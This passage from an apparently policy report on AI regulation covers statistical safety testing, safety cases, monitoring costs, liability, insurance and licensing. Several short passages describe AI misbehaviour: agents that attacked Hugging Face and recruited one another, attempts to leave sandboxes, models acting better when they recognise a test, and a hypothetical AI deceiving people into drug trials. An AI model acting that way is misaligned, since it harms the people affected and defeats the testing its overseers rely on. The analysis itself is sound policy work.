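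*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that testers keep drawing test cases until they can show that the chance of meeting a failure they have not yet seen is below a chosen limit. The guarantee covers only the range of situations from which they draw, so it does not apply if real users behave differently.

Levy and Perl's method loses its formal guarantee on language models for another reason. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the models' confidence scores often did not follow a bell curve. In a case small enough to check every possibility, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, so the method may work well on text even without the guarantee.

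Trials must also be independent, and the failures of AI agents often are not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited one another, so anyone who had watched isolated agents behave well would have learned little about what a connected group would do. Even isolated copies of one model share the same weaknesses. Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of problem by dividing the number of trials by

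1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the results within a group are. With groups of 1,000 and a ρ of only 0.1, three million trials are worth about 30,000 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

Outsiders often cannot convert a laboratory's published results into a failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several such results. OpenAI based one on repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, giving the model 30 attempts at each, and Google, in its Gemini report, allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. None of these counts is a number of independent trials, and a reported 0% may be rounded if the laboratory does not state how many trials it ran. Even careful statistics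 may not be enough. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives bounds for agents attempting multi-step tasks, cautions that its certificates rest on assumptions that audits do not test.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Three million trials without a failure would then establish only how it behaves when it recognises a test. OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

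Nobody can run enough trials to measure the risk of the worst harms. The hypothetical AI system in the last section had a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. By the rule of three, its owner would need about 300 years of operation without a disaster to show that the yearly chance was below 1%. Ten identical systems running side by side would still need 30 years, and their owners would have replaced the models many times by then. Testers can instead count warning signs, such as attempts to leave a sandbox, but they then need an argument that connects those signs to the disaster. Such tests can also cause harm, as in the Hugging Face breach, which began in one.

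### Safety cases

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation set out that kind of argument in a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. They divide it into four parts:

- The scope fixes the model, users and safeguards that the case covers, and how much the model may improve before the developer must write a new case.
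- The objectives state the level of safety that the developer claims to have reached. In their illustration, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below 1 in 10 million.
- The arguments break that claim into smaller ones, such as "the model cannot plan a major cyberattack", and explain why together they are sufficient.
- The evidence supports the smaller claims with test results, reports from outside testers and forecasts of how users might improve the model after release.

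Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise. Testing could not feasibly establish a risk as low as 1 in 10 million a year directly, since by the rule of three that would take 30 million years without such an event. The case must therefore rely mainly on argument.

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it is too weak to do serious harm even if it tries. Developers can no longer make this argument once models become capable enough. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure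 the safety of much more dangerous systems.

Even in older industries, critics argue that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write well and hard to review. According to Buhl and colleagues, most practitioners think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes further difficulties with AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after they have trained it. A developer may also be able to offer only a comparison with an existing system that nobody certified. And if a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may change the model without notice, which can invalidate the safety case. A regulator that relies on a safety case would have to approve a particular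 version of a system and require a new case when the system changes.

By late 2026 OpenAI had begun to use an early form of safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

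The guidelines also cover how a company should review the documents, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, the company must pause all the training that depends on it.

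These guidelines apply to training, not to the use of a finished model. OpenAI went further on 18 November, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or public release. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification.

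The September guidelines contain sensible practices, but Buhl and colleagues stress that a list of good practices is not a safety case, which must argue that the resulting risk is acceptable. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave no company more than a C− for its plans against catastrophe. Its reviewers also doubted some of the evidence that laboratories rely on, objecting that monitoring a model's reasoning detects danger without preventing it. They made this criticism in July, before OpenAI published its guidelines.

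Regulators could limit capability instead of estimating risk directly. On 30 November OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The company suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But its chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published. Because perplexity measures capability, a regulator would still need to judge how much danger a given score implies.

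### What safety costs

The clearest published figure for running costs is OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion a year running models would pay about $200 million more to monitor them. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. Serious alerts go to staff, who must pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

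OpenAI produced the 20% figure itself and warned that the cost varies substantially between tasks. The figure covers only computing power. It leaves out the staff who answer the alerts, protecting model weights from theft, rebuilding research systems after the Hugging Face breach, and alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend. OpenAI gave no sum for its new security work. The figure also leaves out the burden on people whom misuse filters wrongly refuse, such as the defenders at Hugging Face.

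Compliance costs and research budgets are poor measures of what it would cost to make an AI system safe. Complying with the EU's AI Act would mean paying for documents, assessments and staff time, but the act sets no acceptable failure rate, so a company could pay for all of this without anyone knowing how safe its system was. A laboratory may also spend heavily on research and find no remedy.

Making an AI system safe may burden its owner more through delay than through spending on computing power. In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In September, it halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The two pauses total 25 days, about 7% of a year, although they covered different work. OpenAI also acknowledged in November that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

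The cost of a delay depends on whether competitors face it too. Anews reported that OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards. If one company pauses and its customers move to rivals, the rivals gain most of the revenue it loses, so society loses less than the company does. If every company has to pause, each loses less business to the others, and the main cost is that users wait longer for better products. A regulator that relies on one company's estimate could therefore overstate the cost of an industry-wide measure.

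Gathering evidence that a system is safe also costs money. If each trial of an agent cost $10 (an invented figure), the three million failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below one in a million would cost $30 million. Showing a rate below one in a billion would cost $30 billion, which few owners could pay, so an owner may have a safe system and be unable to prove it.

### How falling costs affect a decision

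Some safety costs fall over time. OpenAI will not have to redesign its research systems from scratch for each new model. Faster methods can also make testing cheaper. Exact calculations of failure rates took hours on the small aviation networks and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger ones, while the statistical method that Levy and Perl recommend took less than 16 minutes. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. That could cut costs further, but the company would then depend on the defending models being trustworthy.

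The cost of making a particular model safe may fall after its release, but each new model may start with a high cost of its own. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

If the cost of a safety measure is falling, a regulator has a reason to suspend a system instead of banning it permanently. The invented system brings $4 billion of benefits a year, and its safety measure removes nine tenths of the risk. If the measure costs $6 billion a year today, the regulator should switch the system off. If the cost then fell by 30% a year, it would be about $2.9 billion after two years, and society would gain more than $500 million a year from running the system with the measure, which a permanent ban would forgo.

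The type of ban also affects how fast the cost of making a system safe falls. Owners have little reason to look for a cheaper safeguard if they may run the system without one or if the ban is permanent. A suspension that ends once they have a workable safeguard gives them a reason to find one.

### Deciding when only a range is known

If the measure again costs $3 billion a year, a regulator can decide to require it knowing only that the yearly chance of disaster without it is between 1% and 1.8%, because that whole range lies between the thresholds of about 0.67% and 2%. Estimates for an AI disaster are unlikely to agree so closely, and might run from 0.1% to 5%.

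| Choice | Society's yearly result if the chance is 0.1% | Society's yearly result if the chance is 5% | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it without the measure | gain of $3.5bn | loss of $21bn | $21bn |
| Run it with the measure | gain of $0.95bn | loss of $1.5bn | $2.55bn |
| Switch it off | zero | zero | $3.5bn |

None of the three regulators considered here would let the system run without the measure. One that wants to avoid the worst result would switch the system off. One that wants to keep its largest regret small would require the measure. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice in hindsight, and switching off a system that turned out to be fairly safe would also be an expensive mistake. A third regulator might treat the two ends of the range as equally likely, which gives an average chance of 2.55%, and would narrowly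 favor switching the system off. If it thought the low figure twice as likely as the high one, it would require the measure instead.

Some of the legal tests depend less on where in the range the chance falls. Even if the chance is 0.1%, the measure costs 6.7 times the harm it prevents, so a British regulator using a disproportion factor of 10 would require it across the whole range. A safety floor of 1 in 10,000 a year would bar the system unless the chance was at the very bottom of the range.

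The regulator also needs to know how well the measure works. At a cost of $3 billion, the measure is worth using only if it removes more than three quarters of the risk. If it removed less, society would do better to run the system without it or switch the system off, whatever the chance of disaster. A measure that removes nine tenths of the risk is never the best choice if it costs more than $3.6 billion a year. A regulator can check both figures without knowing that chance.

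Testing a safeguard takes far fewer trials than measuring the risk of a rare disaster. If a monitoring system stops 90 of 100 independent staged attacks, a tester can be 95% confident that it would stop more than 80% of similar attacks. But real attacks may differ from the staged ones, and the attacks the monitor misses may be the most damaging. A regulator would therefore want a result well above three quarters, and a new test whenever the owner changed the model or the monitor.

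## Would liability and compulsory insurance make a ban unnecessary?

An alternative to banning a dangerous AI system is to make its owner pay for all the harm it does and let the owner decide whether to run it. This can work well when the owner can pay, but it works badly for the largest harms, which are the main reason people propose bans.

### The case for making owners pay

Suppose the owner in the invented example must compensate every victim, has enough money to do so, and can charge users the full $4 billion a year that the system is worth. The owner's profit or loss then equals society's net gain or loss. The owner would lose $1 billion a year without the $3 billion safety measure and gain $500 million with it, so it would buy the measure. If the measure cost $6 billion, the owner would lose money either way and would switch the system off. Both choices are also best for society, and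 the owner would make them without an official's order.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that an owner whose assets at least equal the harm it might cause will take the right amount of care, and will engage in a risky activity only if the benefits exceed the cost of care plus the average harm.

Liability and compulsory insurance are attractive because no regulator has to estimate the chance of a disaster. The owner, who usually knows the system better than any official, makes the estimate and loses money if it is wrong. The owner can also revise it as soon as new evidence appears, whereas a ban may stay in force long after the reasons for it have gone. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that liability would slow AI development only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow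 down.

For this to work, the law must impose strict liability, under which the owner pays even if it was careful. Under ordinary negligence law, an owner pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts interpret that narrowly. Weil, a law professor, gives the example of a driver who hits someone with a large car. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer had done the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Under Hand's formula, an owner could also leave out the $6 billion measure and run the system at a loss to society without having to pay anyone.

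Weil wants US courts to impose strict liability for developing frontier AI, as they already do for blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The European Union has moved in a direction less favorable to victims, abandoning its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note this in *Catastrophic Liability*, but argue that voluntary safety standards could still carry weight in American negligence cases, because judges may expect more of a company than its industry's usual practice.

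Strict liability can also lead owners to shut down systems that are worth running. In the original example, the owner keeps only $1 billion of the $4 billion benefit. If it cannot raise its prices, it will shut the system down, and society will lose the possible gain. The economic argument therefore depends on the owner receiving most of the benefits as well as paying for the harm.

### When the harm is larger than the owner

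Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that liability deters owners less when they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 debt like one that creates a $30,000 debt, since either takes everything. In Shavell's larger example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if the plant is not worth its risk, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

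Suppose the owner of the AI system has $50 billion and a disaster would cost $500 billion. The safety measure costs $3 billion and cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.9 percentage points. That saves society $4.5 billion a year but saves the owner only $450 million (0.9% of $50 billion), so the owner won't buy it. Even if the owner's profit is only $1 billion, it comes out $500 million a year ahead by running the system unprotected, while society loses $1 billion.

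The table shows how the owner's choice changes with its wealth. It assumes strict liability and an owner that collects the full $4 billion from users.

| Owner's assets | Owner's yearly result without the measure | Owner's yearly result with the measure | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn | gain of $3.5bn | gain of $0.95bn | Run it without the measure |
| $200bn | gain of $2bn | gain of $0.8bn | Run it without the measure |
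| $350bn | gain of $0.5bn | gain of $0.65bn | Run it with the measure |
| $500bn | loss of $1bn | gain of $0.5bn | Run it with the measure |

Under strict liability, the owner starts to buy the measure once it has about $333 billion to lose. Under negligence law it would do so at $300 billion, because buying the measure would free it from liability, while under strict liability it would still have to pay for any disaster that the measure failed to prevent. Shavell found more generally that the judgment-proof problem distorts care less under negligence than under strict liability. But negligence law still lets careful owners run systems that are not worth having, so switching to it would weaken the case for liability.

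Owners that have the money may also escape payment. They can move assets out of creditors' reach. Victims may not know whom to sue; Hugging Face did not know until several days after it disclosed the July break-in. Weil points out that nobody could bring an ordinary injury claim over election interference by AI. A victim also could not sue a laboratory for publishing research that led a competitor to rush out a dangerous model. Foreign developers may have no assets in the victim's country, and governments respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages.

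### A model of testing, approval and liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) used a mathematical model to compare liability with other regulatory tools. In the model, a developer first decides how novel to make an algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its effects on the public are harder to predict. The developer can then release it to everyone at once or try it on a small group to find out what harm it does. In a second period, the developer either sells the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it.

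The developer suffers from the harm as one member of the public, but ignores what happens to everyone else. If u stands for the algorithm's benefit, h for the harm to each person (on the same scale) and N for the number of households, the developer will sell a tested algorithm whenever

h ≤ u,

but society gains only if

h ≤ u ÷ (N + 1).

In a hypothetical town of 999 households and one developer, the developer's algorithm is worth $1 million to its users. The developer collects all of that value through its price, so it will sell the algorithm unless its own share of the harm exceeds $1 million. But society is worse off once the total harm exceeds $1 million, an average of $1,000 for each household and the developer.

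Guerreiro and colleagues found that it is not enough for a regulator to approve only the algorithms that pass society's test. Approval keeps the worst algorithms off the market, but the developer decides how novel to make an algorithm before the regulator sees it. The developer still ignores the harm that approved algorithms do to other people, and that harm tends to grow with novelty. The developer therefore aims for a riskier algorithm than is best for society.

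Unlimited liability solves this problem because a developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has interests that match society's. It therefore chooses the right level of novelty, tests when it should and withdraws harmful algorithms, so no approval requirement is needed.

The result changes if the developer can never pay more than its revenue, because liability then does little to deter it from risking a much larger harm that may never happen. Suppose the town's algorithm has a 1% chance of doing $500 million of harm. The average harm is $5 million, but the developer expects to pay its victims only $10,000 (1% of its $1 million in revenue), so it releases the algorithm without testing it. Liability would still deter the developer if a test had already shown that the harm was certain, because it would then expect to lose all its revenue and have no reason to sell.

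Guerreiro and colleagues therefore combined the two tools. If the regulator requires a test before release and holds the developer liable for later harm, up to its revenue, the developer makes the best choices for society whenever testing is worthwhile. The test needlessly delays algorithms that are safe enough to release immediately, but the loss is small if the test is short compared with the time people will use the algorithm.

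This solution depends on a test that reveals all the harm, and no test of practical size could reveal a 1% yearly chance of disaster. In a revised paper under the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) allowed some uncertainty to remain after testing. Limited liability for actual harm then fails both before and after the test. A tax on expected harm, paid in advance, leads the developer to make the right decision about release after the test, but the developer is still willing to test the algorithm on too many people.

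### When developers and regulators disagree

The latest version, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), concentrates on a problem that would remain even if every developer could pay in full, which is that developers may believe their systems are safer than regulators think. Suppose the regulator puts the yearly chance of the $500 billion disaster at 1% and the owner puts it at 0.1%. The regulator expects $5 billion of harm a year, but the owner expects to pay only $500 million, so it will run the system without the safety measure and expect to make money. If the regulator is right, liability has failed to deter the owner because the owner underestimated its chance of having to pay.

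A regulator could instead use its own estimate to tax the developer in advance. In the model, though, the ideal tax also depends on the developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot observe. If sounding worried lowered the tax, developers would have a reason to pretend. The regulator would therefore have to set one rate for optimists and pessimists, so some would test on too many people and others on too few.

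Once the test results are in, the regulator's best tax is zero if the algorithm is worth releasing. If it is not, the best tax is the entire sale price, which is effectively a ban.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control testing and release directly. The regulator allows full release if uncertainty about the harm is low. If uncertainty is high, it limits the algorithm to a set number of test users, then approves or withdraws it based on the results. If nobody can reverse a release, as with open weights, the regulator can decide only once, and it should allow the release only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

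This seems to contradict the 2023 finding that approval is not enough, but in the 2026 model the developer already has a finished algorithm and no longer chooses how novel to make it. The 2026 result therefore doesn't address the earlier concern that developers will aim for overly risky designs. A regulator who accepts both results would control release and also keep developers liable, so that they have a reason to build safer systems from the start.

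The 2026 paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also measures society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's estimate of the risk is accurate instead, the same policy will keep useful systems off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay. These conditions often hold for ordinary commercial software. In the case of a possible AI catastrophe, developers may know more, but the two sides may disagree widely and no court could collect the full damages.

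### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes a way to make owners pay for catastrophes that would bankrupt them. Courts would impose punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system did a little harm in a way that suggested it could have done far more. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate them and also pay for the risk it took by using a system that would deceive people.

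The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if there are ten.

In the invented example, ten near misses for every disaster would mean a 10% chance of a near miss each year. If a court charged the owner $50 billion for each one, the owner would expect to pay $5 billion a year, which equals the average yearly harm from the disaster. An owner with $50 billion could just pay once. With only two near misses for every disaster, the court would have to charge $250 billion, and the owner would be judgment-proof again.

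Weil admits that the most dangerous systems may give the least warning. A model that understands its situation might behave well until it has a chance to do much greater harm. Owners could also reduce their payments by fixing the small, visible failures without fixing the cause of the large ones.

To set punitive damages for a near miss, a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe that had not happened, which is the estimate that liability was supposed to spare the regulator. American courts also limit punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards much larger than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, a $50 billion award would be 5,000 times the compensation. A legislature might instead charge owners for near misses through a tax or a fine, but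 it would then need an agency to calculate the risk.

Weil would use liability to address most of the policy problems AI creates. He thinks no prescriptive rules can make frontier AI safe except a global ban on models above some level of capability. But he accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to require approval before release, as they do for medicines.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

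Insurance can make an owner pay for a disaster before it happens. If the owner in the example had to insure against the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be $5 billion a year without the safety measure and $500 million with it. The $3 billion measure would save $4.5 billion in premiums, so the owner would buy it. An owner that could afford neither premium would have to close.

Judgment-proof owners rarely have a reason to buy this much cover voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. As Shavell explained in 1986, part of the premium pays for losses that the owner would otherwise leave its victims to bear. For an owner with $50 billion facing a $500 billion loss, that part is nine tenths of the premium.

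The insurer must also be able to see how careful the owner is. Shavell distinguished between safety devices, which an insurer can inspect cheaply, and the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may be unable to judge. Both kinds of precaution mattered in the Hugging Face breach. An insurer could have checked whether OpenAI had switched on the software that reads its models' reasoning. It would have had much more trouble predicting that on-call staff would respond to a security alarm by advising that the test could continue.

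When an insurer cannot observe how careful an owner is, insurance can make the owner less careful, because the insurer will pay for an accident and the premium has already reduced the money the owner stands to lose. Shavell (2005) found that a minimum asset requirement, which bars owners from an activity unless they have enough money of their own to lose, may then be better than compulsory insurance.

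A minimum asset requirement also shuts out some owners whose activities are worth their risk. The ten-person start-up that wants to run hacking agents might have a valuable idea but very little money. For this reason, Shavell found that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm an owner might cause. *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances* (Shavell 2002), an earlier version of the same work, adds that these requirements are desirable only when the victims are not the firm's customers. They would therefore suit an AI system that attacks strangers' computers better than one that gives its own users poor advice.

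For a possible disaster on the scale of the example, a minimum high enough to change the owner's behavior would be close to a ban, because the owner needs about $333 billion at stake before it will buy the safety measure, and very few companies have that much. The companies that do would also face less competition.

### How insurers have treated AI

In 2025 and 2026, major insurers tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, which Guerreiro and colleagues attribute to uncertainty and disagreement about AI's risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. But over the same period, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell policies covering losses from AI tools that malfunction.

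These developments concern ordinary business losses more than catastrophes. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong price, the loss is small and an insurer can learn from many similar cases. A fault in a widely used model is harder to insure because it could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, and insurers normally rely on only a minority of their customers having accidents at the same time.

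Excluding AI from insurance policies has mixed effects on safety. A company's victims can then claim only against the company's own assets, which worsens the judgment-proof problem. But a hospital that cannot insure an AI system may decide not to use it, or may demand that the developer accept the liability. Exclusions can therefore restrain the use of AI without regulatory action, although they don't stop a developer that is willing to run its own models uninsured.

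### What the United States did about nuclear power

The US government has already dealt with an industry that could not fully insure itself. Kierans and colleagues describe how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps nuclear companies' liability for an accident at the amount of insurance available to the industry. Since 2024, the owner of each large nuclear plant has had to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to deal with any loss beyond that.

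The arrangement gives victims a large fund to claim from, which a single bankrupt company could not provide. It also gives each owner a financial interest in the safety of every other owner's reactors. Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI developers might voluntarily adopt stricter safety standards in return for a similar limit on their liability. But they point out that capping what companies must pay does not reduce the harm an accident can cause.

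Critics object that the cap is a subsidy. Nuclear companies pay no premium for harm above it, so victims or taxpayers bear that risk without compensation. In the invented example, a $16 billion cap would reduce the owner's expected payment from $5 billion a year to $160 million. The other $4.84 billion would be a hidden subsidy, larger than the system's yearly benefit. The safety measure would save the owner only $144 million a year, so the owner would have even less reason to buy it than when the owner could lose $50 billion.

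Defenders of a liability cap can reply that nuclear power benefits people who do not pay the plant's owner, for instance through cleaner air, and that a state may reasonably subsidise those benefits. This holds only if the total benefits exceed the total harm, which is harder to check under a cap because the subsidy never appears in a budget.

Weil argues that a cap makes sense if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. He opposes one for AI because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not how to make a frontier model safe. Alongside the cap and the insurance pool, the United States required reactors to have licences and a level of protection that owners must provide whatever it costs. A government that capped AI developers' liability without similar controls would remove much of the financial pressure on them to make their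 systems safe.

### Is "no insurer will cover it" a good reason for a bar?

The argument for compulsory insurance is that insurers have money at stake and no reason to exaggerate a system's benefits. If no insurer will cover a system at a price its owner can pay, running it would probably expose strangers to a risk the owner cannot pay for. Requiring insurance before granting permission would also spare officials from judging each system.

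Some economic theory supports a bar in these circumstances. Shavell's 2005 model assumes that owners can make an accident less likely but cannot change how much harm it does. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* assumes instead that owners can change the amount of harm but not the likelihood of an accident, and finds that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties can be the best policy. AI owners often control how much harm an accident does, since they decide how many agents to run and what those agents can reach. They can usually affect the probability of an accident too, so neither model fits them exactly.

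The argument against basing a bar on insurers' refusal is that they refuse some risks that are well worth taking. Suppose the chance of the $500 billion disaster were one in a million a year. The average harm would be only $500,000 a year, against a benefit of $4 billion, yet an insurer might still refuse because a single claim could bankrupt it. Insurers also avoid new technologies that have no record of past claims. Such a bar would therefore affect new systems most, including safe ones, and would give private companies a veto over technologies whose public benefits they do not share.

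An insurer's willingness to cover a system is not conclusive either. An insurer with $20 billion that promised to cover a $500 billion claim would itself be judgment-proof, and it could charge a low premium because it would never pay most of it. Regulators would have to check that insurers could pay, as they already do for other kinds of cover.

When insurers refuse to cover an AI system, the regulator's response should depend on why. If they have examined the system and want a premium larger than its total benefits, their estimate is good evidence for a bar. If they refuse because they lack data, the regulator could suspend the system or limit its scale until the owner produces better evidence. If the only obstacle is that the worst loss would be too large for them to cover, the state has to decide whether to carry part of the risk. It then needs its own estimate of the danger, and cannot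 leave the decision to the owner or the insurance market.

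## Should an AI developer have to prove safety before getting a licence?

When a government cannot leave the decision to owners or insurers, it has to judge dangerous AI systems itself, usually with poor evidence. A licence requirement means the owner must show that a system is safe enough before running it, rather than the regulator having to show that it is dangerous before stopping it. An owner that cannot pay for the safety measures or the evidence then stays barred without an official's order.

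### How the burden of proof changes the result

Suppose the law forbids AI agents that attack outsiders' computers in more than one task in 1,000, and a tester watches an agent complete 1,000 tasks without an attack. By the rule of three, the agent's true attack rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so the test does not establish whether the agent is within the limit. Without a licensing law, the agent can run because the regulator cannot prove that it is dangerous. A licensing law would keep it off until its owner proved that it was safe. Another 2,000 tasks without an attack would be enough to prove this, and the law gives the owner a reason to pay for those trials.

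The law will produce some wrong decisions whether or not it requires developers to prove safety. Suppose ten AI systems each bring $4 billion of benefits a year. Nine are harmless and one does an average of $25 billion of harm a year, but nobody knows which. If all ten run, society gains $15 billion a year. If the law requires proof of safety, the dangerous system never runs, and a harmless one runs only if its owner can prove it is harmless. Licensing is better for society if at least four of the nine owners can prove this, because four systems bring $16 billion. If none can, the law is in effect a ban, and society loses the $15 billion. But if two of the ten systems were dangerous, even a ban would be an improvement, because running all ten would cost society $10 billion a year.

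The case for licensing depends on how many unproven systems are dangerous and how many owners of safe systems can prove them safe. A licence requirement also leaves open how safe a system must be. The law might require the owner to pass a cost-benefit test, to show that the cost of further safety measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, or to meet a minimum level of safety.

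### Three proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. Under such a scheme, a developer would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. It would keep the release licence as long as it met safety standards. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest AI, and warned that requiring them for the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

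Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, worked out a scheme in more detail, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would cover any model whose planned training exceeds a set amount of computing power, and would have four stages:

1. Before training, the developer applies for an authorisation. It describes the model, forecasts how the model's abilities will grow, and shows the regulator that its security measures are in place.
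2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to test each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document stating how the developer may release it and which safety measures must continue afterwards.

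*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) makes the strictest proposal. The paper is dated 2025, but Miotti wrote it for Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Anyone planning a training run above a "danger threshold" of computing power would have to give a regulator affirmative evidence that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Above a higher threshold, only a single international research body could train models. He suggested setting the higher threshold at 10²⁴ calculations, which he described as roughly the size of ChatGPT. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, only required companies to report models, and its threshold was a hundred times larger.

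Under voluntary policies, AI companies promise to respond once tests find dangerous abilities. Miotti objects that these policies presume a model safe until someone shows otherwise, the reverse of normal practice in high-risk industries. He would accept evidence such as a convincing case that a system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or proof that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But he acknowledges that AI experts do not know how to prove that a system is safe. If he is right, none of the owners in the ten-system example could get a licence, and his middle tier would amount to a ban until researchers found a method.

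The three proposals differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Anderljung and colleagues would allow a developer to release a model if tests found no severe risk but left considerable uncertainty. The developer would restrict access to the model's weights and monitor the model for perhaps 12 months. The restrictions could then end if no clear evidence of severe risk had appeared, which leaves part of the burden of proof with the regulator. Salvador would forbid release until the developer had shown that it met every requirement, and Miotti would forbid the training run.

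### The firm, the training run or the release

A regulator that acts early can prevent more kinds of harm but has less evidence. When a developer applies to release a model, the regulator can test the finished product. But a release licence would not have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. Anderljung and colleagues give two more reasons to begin regulating at the development stage: thieves may steal a model before its release, and companies often use models internally or let contractors test them first.

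Before training, there is no model to test, so the developer can only forecast how safe it will be. Salvador notes that new abilities sometimes appear suddenly. The developer can still prove some things at that stage, such as how well it protects its weights and whether it records accidents. The United States already requires this kind of permission in other fields. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections.

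A regulator could also license the firm, as banking regulators do. It would examine the company's staff, security and finances once instead of starting again with every model, and it could require the company to hold a minimum amount of assets. The licence would also cover the company's unreleased models. But it would be weak evidence that any particular model was safe, since a competent company can train a dangerous one.

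These licences can be combined. A licence for the firm or the training run would cover theft and internal accidents, and a release licence would cover the finished model's behaviour. Requiring all three licences for every system would multiply the delay, so the training and release licences make most sense for the few models near the frontier.

### Fixed rules or a safety case

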